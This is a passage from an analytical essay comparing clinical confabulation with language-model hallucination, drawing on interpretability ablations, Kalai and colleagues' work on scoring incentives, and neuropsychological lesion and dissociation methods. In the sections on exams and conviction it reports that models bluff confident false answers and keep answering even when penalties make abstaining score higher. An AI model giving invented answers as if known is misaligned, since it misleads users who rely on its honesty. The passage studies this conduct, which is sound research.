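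The author takes this as a sign that the Arabic circuits tolerate less interference. The evidence is weak, because the Arabic version of the Eiffel Tower edit did not have this problem at double strength and the experiment covered only three pairs of names. The word for "ball" is also an imprecise measure, since the Arabic names for basketball, football, volleyball and handball all begin with it. A rise in its probability need not mean that the model has started to treat Batkin as a basketball player.

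The Eiffel Tower result is more informative. In Arabic, the model's top prediction for the tower's city was Dubai. Adding the model's Eiffel Tower features to a prompt about an invented "Glorpnax Tower" raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%, though Dubai still wasn't the top prediction. The features evidently carry the model's associations with a name, whether or not they are true.

This edit is nearly the reverse of a monitoring lesion, because it adds content and removes no check. It also couldn't have reduced abstention, since a base model doesn't abstain by default. One ablation in the replication was better suited to the comparison with confabulation. It removed 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of their invented counterparts. This weakened the model's predictions by 1.8%, compared with 7.0% when 535 random features were removed. If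 the effect grows in proportion to the number of features removed, removing 106 random features would have weakened predictions by about 1.4%, so these results give little reason to think that the shared features are either special or unimportant.

### Guessing without damage

Even an ablation that met every condition would produce behaviour that many language models already show without it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

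They argue that training on text makes errors like this likely even if every sentence in the training data is true. Let *V* be the set of valid statements a model could produce and *E* the set of plausible errors. One can use the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|. If half the test cases are true statements and half are random errors, the result is

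error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep *δ* small.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate is 1/2. With *δ* at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

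A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues think that some systems could avoid hallucination. A program that looked up stored answers, used a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would be a poor model of text, and pretraining aims to produce a good one.

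This differs greatly from confabulation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed pickleball as a base model, it was doing what pretraining had taught it to do, and no part had failed. The psychiatrist could tell whether she was on duty until the aneurysm burst. Researchers can also train models to abstain better. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train the benefit of steering into the model, so that nobody has to intervene while it runs. Abstention trained this way adds to what the model could do before.

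Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that later training destroys calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions, for example, matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new facts first reduced hallucination and then increased it. Among models that nobody has deliberately edited, these are the nearest cases to an acquired loss.

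They are still quite different from a loss of monitoring. The model in the birthday example is perfectly calibrated in the sense the formula uses, yet it gives the wrong date nearly every time. Calibration means that the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. To abstain, it must also use those probabilities to determine whether to answer, which pretraining does not specifically teach a base model to do. Fine-tuning could therefore remove much of a model's calibration while making it better at abstaining.

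### A student in an exam

Fine-tuning reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Abstaining earned no credit in nine of the ten widely used tests they examined. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* adds that tests encourage guessing because developers choose and adjust their models to score well, though the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

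The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and tell the model so in the question. If the aim is for a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, each error should cost

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

points. Guessing then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, and for 90% it costs 9.

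Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

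Kalai and colleagues compare hallucinating models to students who bluff in an exam, which fits an undamaged model better than the comparison with the psychiatrist does. A student who doesn't know when a treaty was signed will write down a plausible year because a blank earns nothing, but would probably admit ignorance to a friend who needed the date. The four models also guessed less when the instructions penalized guessing, which suggests that at least some of their false answers depended on the apparent consequences of guessing.

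The comparison with students also has limits. A student feels the pressure during the exam, whereas training shapes a model's tendency to guess before anyone asks it a question. Students who bluff usually know they are bluffing. DeepSeek-V3 gave a birthday despite instructions to answer only if it knew, and the four models kept answering when doing so lowered their scores. These models might be more like a healthy person who answers too quickly out of habit than one who calculates the odds.

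The same scoring rule could help separate guessing from confabulation in patients. Someone who fills gaps to avoid embarrassment should say "I don't know" more often when wrong answers lose nine points, but a patient who is convinced that a plane is waiting has no reason to change his answer. An ablated model could take the same test. If it still abstained more as the penalty rose, the ablation would have left it with some way of using its uncertainty.

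### The patient's own present

Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation hold false beliefs about where they are and what they have to do. One of the Geneva patients repeatedly thought that guests were coming to dinner and prepared for them. Five others kept trying to leave the unit to go to work. Nahum and colleagues also describe rare patients who fail the reality filtering tests, are disoriented and behave as though they were not in hospital, but hardly speak. These patients appear to have the same underlying fault but do not confabulate, so a study that records only false statements would miss them.

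Questions about Batkin, Norlandia or an invented disease test something else. They resemble the question about Princess Lolita, and most confabulating patients say that they don't know who she is. In their longer questionnaire, Nahum and colleagues found so few false answers to questions that should be answered "I don't know" that they did not analyse them separately. They add that even patients with extremely severe confusion about reality may make no false statements about general knowledge. The most striking confabulators therefore seldom show the main effect that researchers look for in an ablated model, which is more invented answers about unknown entities.

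The comparison fits momentary confabulation better, since some patients do fill gaps when asked a question. It also fits M.L., who answered "tailor" when asked what Baudelaire's sister did for a living. But momentary confabulations seem to have several causes, and nobody has established that a single check fails in all of these patients. A resemblance to this form therefore gives much less support to the idea that the ablated part has the same function as Schnider's filter.

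A closer test would give the model some information that is current and some that is out of date. For example, the model could read two lists of the same words in different orders and report only the words repeated within the second list, as patients do with pictures. Or it could act as an agent over many steps, with instructions that change halfway through. If an ablation made it keep acting on the old instructions while it could still describe both sets correctly, the result would resemble the psychiatrist's search for her patients more than any invented biography of Batkin does.

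### Conviction

According to Nahum and colleagues, patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation are honestly describing a reality they perceive falsely. To compare this with a language model, researchers would need to agree on what counts as conviction in a model, and the obvious criteria can give conflicting results.

DeepSeek-V3 expressed no doubt about any of the three birthdays it gave, but it was unsure when judged by consistency, because each date was different. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats this kind of variation as evidence that the model has no stable underlying belief. The patient who kept preparing for her guests showed nearly the opposite pattern, because her false belief was stable enough to guide what she did that afternoon.

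A third measure is to state a penalty for errors and see whether the model still answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure. By this standard, all four models in the *Nature* study were overconfident. But a model might answer because it misjudged its chances, or because training had made answering a habit that the instructions only partly overcame. Neither amounts to being convinced, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from the score. They could also challenge an answer and see whether the model keeps it, although a model trained to please its users may give up a correct answer as readily as a false one.

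### What the analogy can still offer

Someone who finds the analogy useful can accept that a base model has lost nothing. A chat model has learned to abstain, and an ablation can remove that ability. This is still a loss, even though the model learned the ability late. People learn to read through years of instruction, and a person who can no longer read after a stroke has an acquired deficit. The relevant comparison is between the patient and a chat model after ablation, and the base model shows only what the ablated model might fall back on.

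The analogy also doesn't require embarrassment, a sense of self or a feeling of certainty. According to Nahum and colleagues, Pick suggested in 1921 that the brain might fill gaps in memory automatically and unconsciously, much as it fills the blind spot in vision. On this view, the brain produces something plausible by default, and admitting ignorance takes an extra step. A chat model abstains by default, but fine-tuning added that default to a system that already completed whatever text it was given. Smith and colleagues called their neuroanatomy a metaphor in their paper's title. The analogy here claims more than theirs because it concerns how the parts depend on each other.

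If an ablation only removes a check, the model should then give the answer it was already inclined to give. Researchers could test this by recording the model's most probable answer other than abstention before the ablation and comparing it with the answer the model gives afterwards. A poor match would suggest that the ablation had changed how the model produces answers. The Batkin experiments don't settle the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku named one sport as a base model and a different one after researchers edited its known-answer features, but two arbitrary guesses may differ even when the mechanism is the same.

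The edit that seems most worth testing in this way stopped every layer of Gemma 2 2B from writing along the unknown-entity direction. It greatly reduced abstention, the part of the resemblance that Vicentino's and Ardoin's experiments establish least well, but counting abstentions doesn't show whether the model still answered correctly about known entities. If it did, and equally large random edits had much less effect, the model would resemble a patient with momentary confabulation and preserved general knowledge. That would still give no reason to expect the confusion about time, place and plans that sent the psychiatrist looking for her patients.

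## Inferring separate functions from dissociations

If an ablation stops a model from abstaining but leaves its factual recall intact, the result is a dissociation, meaning that damage impairs one task much more than another. The obvious explanation is that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks. Neuropsychologists have drawn such conclusions from patients for decades, and still argue about when the evidence justifies them.

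### One dissociation or two

In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) use the example of an injured knee to explain why a single dissociation proves little. A person with the injury may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both depend on the knee, because running demands more of it.

The same could be true of abstention. The imaginary chat model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about known entities and abstains on 80 of 100 about unknown ones. After ablation A, it gives 88 correct answers but abstains only 10 times. The ablation may have removed something that only abstention uses. Or both tasks may rely on the same signal, with abstention failing first because it needs more of it. Recall does seem hard to disrupt. Galeone and colleagues had to steer Gemma 2 2B at a strength of 20 before its answers about real things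 got worse, whereas 3.5 was enough to change its output format. An edit that spares recall may therefore have been too weak to affect it.

A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern. The psychologist Elizabeth Bates credits Teuber with the first clear operational definition, in 1955. In the invented model, ablation B supplies the opposite case:

| State of the model | Correct answers about known entities | Abstentions on unknown entities |
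|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 80 |
| Ablation A | 88 | 10 |
| Ablation B | 30 | 78 |

Difficulty alone can't explain these scores. Suppose both tasks depended on a single resource, and that having more of it never made either score worse. Recall is higher after A than after B, so A must have left more of the resource. Abstention should then be at least as high after A as after B, but it is 10 after A and 78 after B.

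This argument requires the model to do better at one task after the first ablation than after the second, and worse at the other task. Suppose instead that ablation C left 85 correct answers and 60 abstentions, while D left 40 and 50. The model would be better at recall than abstention after C and the reverse after D, but better at both tasks after C than after D. D could be more of the same damage, if abstention declines early as damage increases and recall drops sharply later. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this pattern a resource artefact and does not regard it as evidence of separate modules.

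### The case for the inference, and its limits

Reading disorders show why it is attractive to infer separate functions from dissociations. Bullinaria describes a patient, KT, who could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation is that people can read aloud either by looking up whole words in memory or by applying spelling rules, and that each patient had lost one of these abilities.

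Tim Shallice, whose *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) is a standard work on such reasoning, did not think that double dissociations always reveal modules. According to Bullinaria, he listed several kinds of non-modular system that could produce them. One is the visual cortex, where damage in two places can cause blindness in two parts of the visual field, although the cortex forms a continuous map. Inferring modules from a double dissociation therefore requires judging which explanation is most plausible, and that depends on how well one has ruled out the others.

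Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce a double dissociation. Suppose a chat model answers whenever a name is familiar enough to pass a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Lowering the threshold might raise correct answers from 90 to 94 and cut abstentions from 80 to 10. Raising it might instead cut correct answers to 30 and raise abstentions to 98. The scores cross over as they do for A and B, although only the threshold has changed. The earlier argument fails here because a higher threshold helps one task and harms the other.

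Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which two scores move in the same direction across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. Kadlec and van Rooij agree that this pattern is sufficient for inferring at least two processes. The table technically shows it, since A and B each lower both scores, but one score is higher under A and the other is higher under B. However, two of the drops are only two points and could be chance. An ablation that clearly lowered both scores, to 45 and 35 for example, would make the case much stronger. Even then, the two processes might be the threshold and how well the model works overall, rather than recall and abstention.

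Researchers who edit models can also check directly for a change of threshold by looking at what replaced the 60 correct answers lost after ablation B. If the model now mostly abstains on those questions, the edit has probably made it more cautious. If it gives wrong answers, it has probably lost access to the facts.

The inference can also fail when a system does have separate modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that the researchers damaged systematically, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules. Dissociations are still useful because, as the psychologist Nick Chater points out, even a single one is a serious problem for any theory that cannot reproduce it.

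### Plaut's network

The best-known counterexample comes from a small artificial network that simulated deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "forest" as "tree". Most patients with the disorder read concrete words better than abstract ones. PW, for example, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, showed the reverse pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. He could read "applause" and "inferior" but not "milk" or "tree". These opposite patterns might suggest that the brain handles concrete and abstract words separately.

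Plaut and Shallice trained their network to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Plaut and Shallice represented the meanings with 98 features, such as "made of metal" and "has duration". Concrete words had an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, because people can usually say more about what a concrete word refers to.

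The network first converted letters into a rough meaning through a layer of 10 intermediate units. Another 10 "clean-up" units received this meaning and sent signals back to the units that represented it. Over several steps, this loop pulled the rough meaning towards one that the network had learned. Further layers turned the meaning into sounds. After training, the network pronounced all 40 words correctly.

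Plaut and Shallice then damaged one set of connections at a time in the part of the network that derives meanings. They used nine levels of severity, from 5% to 70%, and made 50 random lesions of each kind. These were the average results for two of them:

| Damage | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
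| 70% of connections from meanings to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The scores cross over, so different amounts of the same damage cannot easily explain them. Plaut and Shallice argue that concrete words, which have many features, engage the clean-up loop strongly, so the loop can often repair their meanings when the route from the letters is damaged. Abstract words get less help from the loop and depend more on the direct route, so many of them survive when the loop is badly damaged. Mild or moderate damage to the loop produced no significant difference between the two kinds of word.

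They also looked for signs of this division of labour in the undamaged network. Concrete words drove most clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words left many of them in between, as the explanation predicts. But they also expected abstract words to have better-organised meanings before the loop took effect, and found the opposite.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined this double dissociation in detail and argued that the network has no separable components and that its specialisation does not correspond clearly to its structure. He also found that individual lesions of equal size varied in their effects, which he thought raised doubts about single-case studies. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, although damage to each usually produced a different one. A researcher who saw only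 two of these damaged networks might therefore find a double dissociation between lesions in the same place. Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in another network with a single route, and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, with letters connected directly to meanings and the meaning units connected to each other. Damage to the connections from the letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite. Damage among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. The first result supports Plaut's point about single cases, though the researchers counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, as a disproportionate impairment.

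### Replies to Plaut

Bullinaria replies that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged pathways differ in how much they contribute to reading concrete and abstract words, and whether that makes them modules depends on the definition. He suggests that researchers avoid the word. His reply seems right about the average results, which show a real difference between the pathways. But it would be a mistake to infer that one pathway is for concrete words and the other for abstract ones, since the network uses both for every word.

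Bullinaria also warns that a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce a dissociation in an arbitrary direction. He compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. In the smaller network, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the sum of all contributions, because others cancelled them out, but this was rare in the larger one. Earlier work by Bullinaria and Chater had found that apparent double dissociations became single ones as networks grew. Plaut and Shallice's intermediate and clean-up layers had only ten units each, which may help explain why lesions in the same place had such varied effects.

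But size does not remove the problem entirely. Bullinaria himself later produced a crossover in a network with 100 hidden units. It had learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions, which appeared about 30 times as often in training. Both regularity and frequency protected items from damage, but at different rates. He could impair either the regular items or the exceptions more by removing particular numbers of units or connections. He notes that real languages have a similar balance, since irregular words tend to die out unless they are common.

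Tests of recall and abstention have a similar confound, because known entities usually appear far more often in training data than unknown ones. If an ablation harms only answers about unknown entities, the cause may be their rarity. Comparing famous entities with obscure ones that the model still knows would help show whether rarity is the cause. Researchers can also repeat an ablation with many random variations and report all the results, to avoid treating two extreme cases as typical.

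### Memory without confabulation, and the reverse

Amnesic patients who don't confabulate provide half of the evidence for a double dissociation between memory and monitoring. McCormick and colleagues know of no equivalent of confabulation in patients with hippocampal damage. These patients may get individual facts wrong, but their accounts are consistent, and they generally realise that their memory is poor. Amnesic patients with damage around the hippocampus can also distinguish information that is relevant now from information that was relevant earlier.

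The other half of the double dissociation would be a patient who confabulates despite near-normal memory. Studies of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation are unlikely to include one, because amnesia is part of the definition. A patient with good memory who kept leaving the hospital for a job she no longer had would fall outside the category, even if her false beliefs were similar to those of patients within it. Confabulation is therefore usually found with amnesia partly because of how researchers define the disorder.

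Some evidence suggests that memory loss and confabulation can occur independently. Schnider reports that how much confabulating patients can store in memory depends on how far their damage extends towards the back of the brain, but that this extent is unrelated to their confusion about reality. McCormick and colleagues found that memory after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex ranges from dense amnesia to minimal impairment. They also discuss Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848. Two weeks after the accident, he could remember visitors and several things that had happened since. His mother later said that he entertained his nephews and nieces with stories of extraordinary adventures that had never happened, and McCormick and colleagues suggest that he may have been confabulating. However, he may have known that the stories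 were untrue.

Schnider's recognition task provides better evidence. Amnesic patients who do not confabulate tend to do badly in the first run but no worse in the second, whereas some confabulators do as well as healthy people in the first run and much worse in the second. A single factor might still explain this crossover. A patient who barely remembers the first run has few old memories to mistake for recent ones, so a weak memory could protect against errors in the second run.

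A strong memory of the first run does not by itself cause the errors, because healthy subjects remember that run well and still reject the pictures they should. Confabulators with equally good first-run scores must differ from them in some other way. The results therefore support a double dissociation between recognising pictures and judging whether the memory of them is current. This dissociation does not extend to memory in general, because the same confabulators fail tests of delayed recall.

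### Detecting and abstaining in different models

Gemma 2 2B detects fakes but usually invents answers about them, while Llama 3.2 1B abstains on every fake. Galeone and colleagues interpret this contrast as a double dissociation. Because Llama's detecting and abstaining directions are also nearly perpendicular, they argue that its abstention does not come from detection, and conclude that the two are separate computations.

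This contrast is between two unedited models rather than two damaged ones, but a more serious problem is that Llama detects fakes too. Fake and real entities lay 12.5 times as far apart along its detecting direction as along a random one. It also answers questions about real entities and declines those about fakes, so it must be able to tell them apart. Galeone and colleagues accept that some such signal must reach Llama's output, perhaps by a route their directions do not capture. Gemma therefore detects fakes without reliably abstaining, while Llama detects them and abstains. Neither model abstains without detection, so this is a single dissociation.

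Their steering results also suggest that Llama's detecting direction plays some part in its abstention. They built a Llama equivalent of the rotated direction they had used on Gemma, which consists mostly of the detecting direction. Subtracting it made Llama invent answers to 12 of 15 questions about fakes and did not harm its answers to 15 questions about real things. But the rotated direction also contains some of the abstaining direction, and that part may have caused the effect.

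The missing half of the double dissociation is hard even to define, because a model that could not tell real entities from fakes could not abstain selectively on the fakes. It could only abstain on everything, on nothing or at random. It might still be able to abstain for some other reason, such as an instruction to decline all questions about sport, or a passage that lacks the answer.

A convincing demonstration would therefore need two ablations in the same model. One would stop the model from abstaining on unknown names but leave its distinction between known and unknown names intact. The other would destroy the distinction, so that the model abstained equally often on both kinds of name but could still decline questions about sport when told to. Researchers would have to train a new probe after each ablation, because a model can represent the same distinction along several directions,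 and an old probe might fail to detect one that remained. They would also need to show that random ablations of the same size had neither effect.

### Averaging over people, models and prompts

The two halves of a double dissociation usually come from different patients, so the inference depends on universality, the assumption that the patients' cognitive systems were organized the same way before the damage. If PW and CAV had learned to read in different ways, their opposite deficits might reflect that difference rather than damage to two parts of a shared system.

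Averaging over patients does not solve this, and can hide a dissociation. If the two ablations in the first table were patients, their average scores would be 59 and 44, which would look like a general decline and match neither patient. Caramazza concluded in 1986 that researchers could draw valid inferences about normal cognition only from single cases. But Plaut's simulations suggest that a single case may be an unusual result of a common kind of damage. Reporting every individual score, as Nahum and colleagues did, guards against both problems.

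Pooling results from different language models is riskier than averaging over patients, because the models may differ in design, training data and fine-tuning. An average over the models that Galeone and colleagues tested would hide most of what matters about abstention. The models had similar angles between the detecting and abstaining directions, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B abstained on only about 40% of fakes, whereas Llama abstained on all of them. The strength needed for steering, relative to the length of the residual stream vector, was about 21% in Gemma, 6% in Llama and 2% in Qwen. The larger Gemma 2 9B damped the same intervention instead of amplifying it.

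The nearest equivalent to a group of healthy people is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the initial weights. Malharin and colleagues trained ten such networks and damaged ten copies of each. The results from different seeds were thoroughly mixed, so the choice of starting network mattered little. This is encouraging for universality, but the networks were tiny, and the researchers had chosen to damage them at a stage of training when they varied little. Developers usually release only one trained version of a language model, so testing Gemma 2 2B on a thousand prompts is still a study of one individual.

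Pooling over prompts is more like testing one patient many times. It reduces noise, but only if the prompts all depend on the same mechanism. The unedited Gemma 2 2B abstained on 60% of one set of questions about invented things and 13% of another. An ablation that eliminated abstention would lower the rate by 60 points on the first set but only 13 on the second. A researcher who saw only the second result might think the ablation had little effect.

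Fine-tuning can change what a direction indicates even within one model. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, real entities lay closer than fake ones to the uncertain end of the word-based detecting direction, but the order was reversed in the chat version. Pooling data from the two versions would make the direction look much less informative than it is in either.

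## Inferring location from lesions and from selected features

A dissociation can suggest that two functions are separate without showing where either takes place. To locate a function, neuropsychologists compare the sites of damage in many patients, while interpretability researchers look for the features that best track the function and then ablate them. Both methods can identify the wrong location, though for different reasons.

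### Where the damage lies in patients who confabulate

Schnider superimposed the lesions of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks to months. The damage overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. When healthy people performed a similar version of his recognition task, their brain activity peaked in the same area. He adds that, excluding people with dementia or a confusional state, every published patient with a localized lesion had damage there or in a region directly connected with it.

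An overlap map shows where confabulating patients tend to have damage, but patients who don't confabulate may have damage in the same place. Imaging healthy people avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where lesions fall. The experiments linking this area to extinction in monkeys also avoid it, because damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes did not impair extinction. However, an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it, and a monkey that keeps choosing a stimulus that is no longer rewarded is not confabulating.

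In *Confabulation: damage to a specific inferior medial prefrontal system*, Turner, Cipolotti and colleagues (2008) selected patients by their damage rather than by their symptoms. They put questions designed to provoke confabulation to 38 people with frontal lesions, 12 with lesions further back and 50 healthy people. The frontal group confabulated more. Patients with orbital or medial damage gave false answers about both their own past and the date and time. Patients with damage to the outer side of the left frontal lobe gave false answers only about their past, and those with damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe only about the date and time. Every patient whose confabulation total was outside the normal range had damage to the orbital region or the lower part of the anterior cingulate, a neighbouring area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

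Unlike an overlap of confabulators' lesions, this design includes people with frontal damage who answer normally. But it does not show that everyone with damage in the critical area confabulates. The comparison with posterior damage is also weak. If 10% of patients with posterior damage confabulated abnormally, a sample of 12 would still have a 28% chance of including none who did (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

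*Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* took a third approach. It collected 25 lesion sites from published cases, then used brain scans from 1,000 people to find the regions functionally connected to each site, meaning that their activity rises and falls together. The lesions were in many different places, but all 25 sites were connected to the mammillary bodies, two small structures at the base of the brain that Korsakoff's syndrome typically damages.

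The researchers compared these sites with 135 lesions that had caused various other symptoms, 32 that had caused delusions and 53 that had caused amnesia. The connection to the mammillary bodies distinguished confabulation from the first two groups, and a stronger connection to the orbitofrontal cortex distinguished it from amnesia. Perhaps the mammillary link reflects the amnesia that most confabulating patients have, and the orbitofrontal link reflects whatever makes some amnesic patients confabulate.

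### The dual-lesion hypothesis

That reading fits the dual-lesion hypothesis, which holds that confabulation requires both frontal damage and damage that causes amnesia. The hypothesis would explain why many amnesic patients and many patients with frontal damage never confabulate. Turner and colleagues also concluded that some memory impairment seems necessary, although scores on ordinary tests of executive function explained little about who confabulated.

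Both halves of the hypothesis have apparent counterexamples. *Confabulation: A Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry?*, a review in *Psychiatric Times*, cites patients who confabulated with no sign of frontal damage or executive problems, and others who did so with no memory deficit. It also notes that confabulation usually disappears in the later stages of Korsakoff's syndrome, while the memory problems remain. A supporter of the hypothesis would have to say that the frontal problem had improved by then.

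The patients without frontal damage are a problem for the dual-lesion hypothesis, but not necessarily for Schnider's claim. The regions connected with his critical area include the dorsomedial nucleus of the thalamus, deep in the brain, so damage there could disrupt the same system. His claim can therefore account for more patients, but it is also harder to refute, because a lesion in any of several places would support it. The patients with normal memory are hard to assess because the review defines confabulation broadly, including errors on memory tests, which healthy people also make.

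A ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which the psychiatrist had, is the most familiar cause of spontaneous confabulation, but it is a poor test of the dual-lesion hypothesis. The artery supplies both the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the basal forebrain, a nearby region where damage can itself cause amnesia. A single rupture can therefore cause both lesions the hypothesis requires, and patients who have both can't show whether one would have been enough.

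### When one artery damages neighbouring regions

The same problem can make an innocent region appear responsible. Suppose that damage to either half of region A causes confabulation, and that its neighbour, region B, has nothing to do with it. One artery supplies both regions, and whenever it damages part of A it also damages B. Researchers examine 40 invented patients:

| Damaged tissue | Patients | Patients who confabulate |
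|---|---|---|
| First half of A, and B | 10 | 10 |
| Second half of A, and B | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| Neither A nor B | 18 | 0 |

All 20 confabulating patients have damage to B, compared with two of the other 20. Each half of A is damaged in 10 of the confabulating patients. Damage to B therefore correctly classifies 38 of the 40 patients, while damage to either half of A alone correctly classifies only 30. A test of one location at a time would favour B. A test of A as a whole would classify all 40 correctly, but the researchers don't know A's boundaries, which they are trying to find.

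Studying 4,000 similar patients would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. The informative patients are the two with damage to B alone, and such patients may be very rare if problems with the artery seldom damage B without A.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured this bias using scans of 581 people with acute strokes. They invented functions with known locations, because nobody knows the location of any real function well enough to check a map against it. They treated one tiny cube of brain tissue at a time as the sole site of a function, and labelled each patient as impaired if the lesion included that cube. Then they applied the standard method, which tests each location separately, and measured how far the centre of the region it identified was from the true site.

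They repeated this for 90,469 sites, and the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors tended to follow the branches of the brain's arteries. When damage to either of two distant areas could cause the deficit, the standard method placed the critical region mostly outside both. This matters for Turner's result, which also involves two possible areas, though those areas are adjacent.

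A method that considered damage across the whole brain at once found both areas in the same simulation. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) similarly found smaller errors with two methods of this kind than with two that tested regions separately. *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (Nachev, 2014), a reply to a commentary on the study by Mah's group, stressed that the main reason to use such methods is the complicated pattern of lesions. Researchers therefore need them even when a function depends on a single place.

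The figure of 15.7 mm does not transfer directly to confabulation, because Mah's patients had blocked arteries rather than burst aneurysms. But the orbitofrontal overlap could be biased in the same way. If a burst aneurysm damages this area more consistently than it damages the tissue responsible for confabulation, the overlap will be greatest in the wrong place. Schnider's disorder also follows head injuries, but these share some of the same bias because they often bruise the underside of the frontal lobes, where the brain rests on rough bone.

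Mah and colleagues think that reliable mapping with their preferred method would take hundreds to thousands of patients, but the studies of confabulation included 14, 25 and 38. The best evidence for an orbitofrontal contribution is therefore the agreement between patients' lesions, brain imaging of healthy people and studies of monkeys. The layout of the arteries could explain where the patients' lesions fall, but not all three kinds of evidence. Together they support a general area much better than a precise boundary.

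### The dispute over lesion network mapping

The study of 25 lesion sites used lesion network mapping, a technique for explaining how lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. Researchers map each patient's lesion onto a standard brain and look up that location's connections in scans of healthy people. They then look for regions connected to most of the lesions.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the core of this procedure reduces to simple arithmetic. Let *C* be a table in which each row lists how strongly one brain region is connected to every other region. Apart from scaling, the final map is

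map = sum of the rows of *C* that correspond to the lesions

Suppose a brain has a hub and three other regions, P, Q and R. The hub has a connection of 0.6 to each of the others, which have connections of only 0.1 to each other. If P and Q are lesioned, the hub's connections to the lesioned regions total 1.2, and R's total 0.2. If Q and R are lesioned, the hub's total is again 1.2, and P's is 0.2. The hub has the highest total in both cases, even if the two pairs of lesions cause entirely different symptoms.

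With enough scattered lesions, the map approaches the sum of all the rows, which is the same for every disorder. In simulations, sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions produced maps whose correlation with this sum was above 0.62. van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps and found that 78 were significantly related to the sum. Published maps for amnesia and psychosis correlated with each other at 0.80.

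The finding that all 25 confabulation sites were connected to one structure is therefore less impressive than it sounds. A region connected to 97% of the brain would be connected to all 25 randomly placed lesions almost half the time (0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47). However, the regions that appear most often in published maps are the insula, the anterior cingulate and parts of the frontal cortex. If the confabulation map showed only the brain's general hubs, we would expect it to highlight those regions and not the mammillary bodies.

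Clustered lesions create a different problem, because the map then mainly reflects the network they lie in. The confabulation sites might share a connection to the mammillary bodies partly because many of them are in closely related regions, in which case the map would only repeat information already contained in the lesion locations.

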